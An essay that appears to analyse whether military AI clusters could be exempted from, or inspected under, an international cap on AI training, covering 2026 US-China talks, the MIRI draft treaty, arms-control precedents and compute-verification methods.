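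Secrecy is another serious reason for an exemption. An inspector who learned what an intelligence agency was computing might learn whom it was watching, and a register of military data centers would give an enemy a list of targets. Mixing civilian and military work makes the targeting problem worse, because under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions a civilian building can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how this rule applies to data centers, models and training data that both sectors use. The paper recommends that institutions separate military and civilian staff, computers and funding, much as a treaty would have to separate exempt chips from commercial ones.

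Some governments would also want a military model as insurance. If a rival cheated and built a far more capable AI, a state that had obeyed the treaty might have no defense. But the MIRI draft leaves states some insurance, because they may keep their chips and use them for permitted work. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could expel the inspectors and match Grok 4 in about two months. Scher and colleagues count this short delay as a weakness of their plan, and note that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states also dismantled the chips and the factories. But for a government worried about cheating, the chips are a useful reserve, because no one has to train a dangerous model in advance.

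A secret model would also be a poor deterrent, because a rival can only be deterred by something it knows about. Deterrence is a better argument for an exemption that includes declarations than for one that lets a state hide the whole project.

### What the United States and China have discussed

Public accounts of the talks between the United States and China through late November 2026 mention no training cap, so the two governments have had no reason to negotiate an exemption. Their statements still give some idea of whether an exemption would persuade them to sign a treaty with a cap.

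At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He claimed that the country led China by at least a year and did not want to open American AI work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

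The United States and China do not use the same name for the technology. China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt "super intelligence" itself, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A treaty that banned "superintelligence" would need to define the term carefully, or American officials could read the treaty as a ban on all AI.

Experts interviewed by VOA expected the talks to produce a way to report incidents rather than a general agreement on AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. If the channel depends on company reports, an accident in a classified military training run might never reach it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than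 the modest results in September.

The plans for the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, were also modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng were due to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a plan to share testing methods. Shared testing standards could make finished models safer, but they would not determine who may train larger ones.

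In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that he thought would constrain AI, while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

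The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, restricts how armed forces use AI. A government could secretly train an AGI model of any size and still keep the promise, provided that people made the final decisions about major operations. The Chinese version is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency's account, in which Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The goal of human control could in principle justify a training cap, but Xi is not reported to have proposed one.

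Trump's stated objections suggest that, at least in 2026, exempting the armed forces would not be enough to get the United States to sign a cap. He said after the summit that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value," Frudd reports. Most of that value belongs to companies, and a defense exemption would not protect it.

Bessent told CNBC that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The US government could use that reasoning to argue that the largest training runs of several American companies all served a defense purpose. A broadly worded exemption might then cover most of the industry that the cap was supposed to restrain.

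China would have its own reason to reject an equal exemption. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* and AsiaOne. If both armed forces could train AI without limit, the country with more and better chips would gain the most. The United States would lose its lead under a complete ban, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so American negotiators might insist on an exemption. China might still accept one if it expected to catch up in chips or cared more about keeping inspectors out of its own bases.

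Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs were the main issue still unresolved between them. The American position on AI could change after the Super Intelligence Force delivers its report, due around February 2027.

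## Could military clusters be inspected without exposing secrets?

A treaty could hold military clusters to the same training cap as all others and change only how inspectors check them. Under this approach, which arms control specialists call managed access, inspectors see enough to judge compliance while the host shields secrets unrelated to the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the host of a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. These precautions do little to hamper a search for nerve gas, but they would prevent inspectors from finding a training run, because inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves.

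### The MIRI draft's rules for sensitive sites

Paragraph 5 of Article VII in the MIRI draft lets the technical body vary its checks based on how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is. At sensitive sites, the body could rely more on automated checks and less on visits by foreign inspectors, who would face tighter security. Scher and colleagues concede that other states might think this unfair.

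A bigger problem is that automated checks are the least mature. Scher and colleagues expect that chip owners could get around today's remote monitoring, so for now they would want the chips either monitored continuously on site or switched off. Article VII also requires owners to power down any cluster about which the technical body cannot get enough assurance, and to let inspectors confirm that it stays off. An intelligence agency that refused foreign visitors might therefore have to leave its chips idle until better tools existed. However, the United States or China could presumably veto an order to switch off its own cluster.

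The rules on training data would also affect armed forces. Suppose an army wants to train a translation model on intercepted messages in a run large enough to need approval. The technical body's staff could examine all the messages under supervision but not take any files away. A log would record what they opened, though a reviewer could still remember a name from the messages.

The technical body can also demand copies of the model during and after training. It must share everything it receives, including monitoring data, with both the United States and China. Under a separate article, states get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, so Scher and colleagues presumably did not intend the body to share the weights. But the draft would still require it to send monitoring data from American military clusters to China, and from Chinese ones to the United States.

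Under the draft treaty, no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and both the accuser and the host must approve the inspectors. During the 24 hours before the host must open the site, foreign officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but made them easier to block. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it, whereas the draft requires every council member to approve it. Even though inspections are harder to block under the Convention, no country requested a challenge inspection in its first 28 years.

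A day's notice of an inspection is enough time to hide a model. The weights of Llama 3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so they fit on one portable drive, and they could also be sent over a network, where a search at the gate wouldn't find them. Moving thousands of chips in a day would be much harder. Challenge inspections are therefore more useful for exposing an undeclared cluster than for finding out what a declared one has computed.

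### Why inspectors could count missiles from outside

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best precedent for checking a military site without going inside. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Each could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah, for as long as 13 years. According to Scher and colleagues, the inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The x-rays mattered at Votkinsk because the Soviet Union still made a permitted missile there whose first stage looked like a banned missile's first stage.

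The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the treaty's first few years. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their exact shape. The two sides also exchanged nearly all the telemetry (measurements a missile radios back in flight) from their missile tests, along with the equipment needed to read it. Of these precedents, the telemetry exchange is the closest to monitoring a computer, because it showed what a machine had done.

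Training runs are harder to inspect than missiles. A missile has a minimum size and weight, so inspectors can ignore any truck too small to hold one. They can count missiles without learning how the guidance system works, and a banned missile remains a violation for as long as it exists. Inspectors can't identify a training run from the outside, because the same chips use power and give off heat whether they are training a model, translating messages or simulating a reactor. The training cap also limits the total operations in a run that may last for weeks, so inspectors need a record of past work, which they cannot get by looking at the chips on the day they visit.

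Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think satellites and spies can reveal the broad outline of a country's investment in computing but cannot reliably show what the computers are doing. At a military cluster, the inspected state would therefore have to help inspectors establish how many chips are there, whether they are training a model, and how large the training run is.

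### Counting the chips

The number of chips is the easiest of these to check. Inspectors can compare a random sample of chips with the register and use sealed cameras to detect later removals. They can also visit during construction to make sure the building has no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe all these methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

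Sampling saves a lot of work. Suppose a state registers 10,000 chips at a base but secretly moves 100 of them elsewhere. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The 100 missing chips would need almost four months to reach the MIRI draft's cap, so inspectors who came every month would have several chances to notice.

A count reveals the cluster's location and capacity, but nothing about its mission. One objection is that a register would give an enemy a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This reply is persuasive for large data centers, which satellites can find anyway, but less so for a small cluster inside an intelligence headquarters.

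### Telling training from other work

Inspectors could require slow cables between servers, because running a finished model (inference) does not need the fast connections that training does. Article VII of the MIRI draft allows such limits. This method exposes very little, because an inspector can check the cables without seeing what analysts ask the model.

But slow connections may not prevent training for long. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, which would make slow connections a much weaker barrier. Limiting connection speeds would also interfere with lawful military work that needs fast connections, such as large simulations.

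Patterns in power use and network traffic could also help inspectors distinguish training from inference. Baker and colleagues consider this a useful supplement, but too coarse to check detailed rules by itself. Such monitoring could also expose secrets. An inference cluster uses more power when people ask it more questions, so a rival with a live feed from its meters might learn that intelligence analysts were unusually busy the night before an operation. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the meters weeks later, on site and with the host watching, but they would then also detect violations later.

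Some military clusters do work unrelated to AI, and proving this may be harder than proving that a chip is only running an approved model. A weapons laboratory that simulates explosions on AI chips would not want to show its code to foreigners. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could move the work to other kinds of chips. The simulations might run more slowly, but inspectors would have less reason to ask about them. If the work stayed on AI chips, the two sides would need a special way to check it, such as re-running parts of a simulation on a computer they both trust.

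### Measuring the size of a run

To find out how large a training run was, inspectors can add up the work that the owner declares and compare it with the work the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. One version calculates

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × efficiency).

Efficiency here is the fraction of the chip's maximum speed that the work achieves. Power meters show how many hours the chips were active. If the declared work accounts for nearly all those hours, few are left for a secret training run.

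Suppose 10,000 H100-equivalents are active for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, each chip does 3.6 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. If the owner declares 2.3 × 10^25 operations, they account for about 6.4 million chip-hours. The missing 0.8 million would be enough for

0.8 million × 3.6 × 10^18 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP,

or almost three times the cap. But an honest owner whose software was 11% less efficient than the inspectors assumed would show the same gap. According to Baker and colleagues, efficiency can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware.

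A cap as low as the MIRI draft's is therefore hard to enforce with this method. The same cluster could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year, so to rule out one run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.3% of its work. When Meta trained Llama 3, its chips' speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day alone, which is more than that margin. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for the easier task of catching thousands of chips working for months. Two thousand chips working for two months would do about ten times as many operations as the cap allows.

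Inspectors would also need to know that the declared work took place. For a training run, the owner could save copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them with the same code and data, and check whether the result nearly matches the second copy. A dishonest owner might join pieces of different runs or write code that loads a result prepared in advance. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring a random starting point and data order that they can check later. Researchers have tested some of these defenses, but only in limited experiments, and someone may still find a way around them.

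To check that a cluster ran the inference its owner declared, inspectors have to run some of the same queries again. This is more awkward for an intelligence agency, because its queries may name people under surveillance.

### Checking secret work in a shared room

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that checks suitable for ordinary data, such as traffic patterns, might be impractical for state secrets. Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues make similar proposals, in which a computer processes the secrets and gives the inspectors very little information. Harack and colleagues would install simple monitoring devices in data centers and analyze the records in a separate data center that both sides had verified.

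In what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, the inspecting side would supply and guard the computers so that it could believe the results. The host would control the room around them, block radio signals, and search people as they left. Code, data and weights could enter, but usually only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" could come out. A thousand pass-or-fail answers contain at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 letters of ordinary text.

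Even a one-word answer can reveal a secret if the question is precise enough, as it might be if an inspector tested whether a dataset mentioned a particular agent. The host would therefore want to approve every test, but if it knew all the tests in advance, it could prepare data to pass them. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting what a secret test may read and how much it may report. These limits would help with questions about FLOP, which don't require searching for names. They would be less reassuring if inspectors also wanted to test what a military model could do.

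### Which methods have people tested?

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that the right verification tools could let the two countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on tools that work even when the data center's owner tries to defeat them. The table, based mainly on the assessment by Baker and colleagues, separates what people had tried by mid-2025 from what remained to be done.

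| Method | Already tried | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, seals and inspectors | Routine at nuclear sites, where the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals | Procedures for AI clusters |
| Confidential Computing, which encrypts data while a chip works on it | A UK pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined for confidential safety tests | Protection from a state that controls the building |
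| Signed records of a chip's work | A limited open-source version | Proof that the owner left nothing out |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Limited experiments | Wider tests against fraud |
| Accounting based on power use | Ordinary power meters | Accurate estimates of operations from power |
| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Proposed | New hardware to capture all the traffic |
| Trusted clusters | Proposed | Buildings and computers that both sides accept |

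The UK test is encouraging because it involved real companies and confidential material. But both sides wanted it to succeed, and a state running a secret project would not. Security features built into chips have a mixed record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technology. If a software update could not fix a flaw, owners might have to replace the chips. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

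Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chip security features that could resist a capable state acting in secret. Both periods start only when serious work begins, so the tools may not be ready by 2030. Researchers may have made progress since, but a government that wanted to inspect a military cluster in 2026 would be safest relying on people, cameras and switched-off chips.

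### Objections from armed forces and intelligence agencies

Many officials would probably feel about their computers the way the Brazilian admiral felt about his navy's nuclear sites, and some of their reasons for resisting inspectors would be good.

A monitoring device could secretly spy on its host, since it would sit close to classified work for years and a rival might have helped to build it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design, keep the devices off the internet and let the host take a random sample apart. The inspectors would need seals to show that the host had not altered the rest. This is a plausible solution for a power meter. A device that reads traffic between chips is more complicated and has access to much more information, so its host would have more reason to worry.

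Officials might object even more strongly to remote shutdown, because a hostile power might find a way to trigger it during a war. The MIRI draft lists it as a possible monitoring method and would let the Executive Council disable chips if the Council could not verify compliance. Requiring both the United States and China to approve a shutdown would prevent either from legally using it against the other, but would not stop a hacker. Baker and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which the host keeps control of the permissions its chips need to operate, and inspectors can see each one it grants. The MIRI draft does not make remote shutdown compulsory, so negotiators could leave it out at military sites.

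Foreign inspectors might also be spies, a risk that existed at missile plants too. The usual precautions are to escort them everywhere and agree beforehand on what they may ask. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. For instance, an army could put its logistics model in an ordinary data center and keep only its most secret work at its intelligence headquarters. Inspectors would then have fewer difficult sites to visit, though an official might reply that the most important military uses of AI are the ones that have to stay at sensitive sites.

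### How much doubt would remain?

Several imperfect checks can together give a state reasonable confidence. Suppose inspectors have three independent ways to detect a prohibited run, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

In the earlier toy model, these checks would easily reassure a state that was 60% suspicious of its rival, but not quite reassure one that was 90% suspicious. Real checks would also be less independent than those in the model, because a government could use the same small, loyal team to write false declarations, prepare fake training records and answer the inspectors' questions.

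Baker and colleagues warn that a cheating state will look for the system's weakest part, which might be an undeclared site. At a declared site, inspectors would mostly be unsure about runs that are small relative to the cluster. If the owner of 10,000 chips secretly repeated the Grok 4 run, it would struggle to account for more than a year of computing time. A run at the MIRI draft's cap would leave little more than a day to account for.

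Negotiators could reduce this doubt by allowing fewer AI chips at the most sensitive sites. To rule out a training run of 10^24 FLOP over a year, inspectors could leave no more than 0.3% of the work unexplained on 10,000 chips, 3% on 1,000 chips, or about 32% on 100 chips. A site with 100 chips might need little more than a power meter and a few visits. If a government refused even that, it could declare the total number of chips its armed forces owned, though other states would have no way to check the figure.
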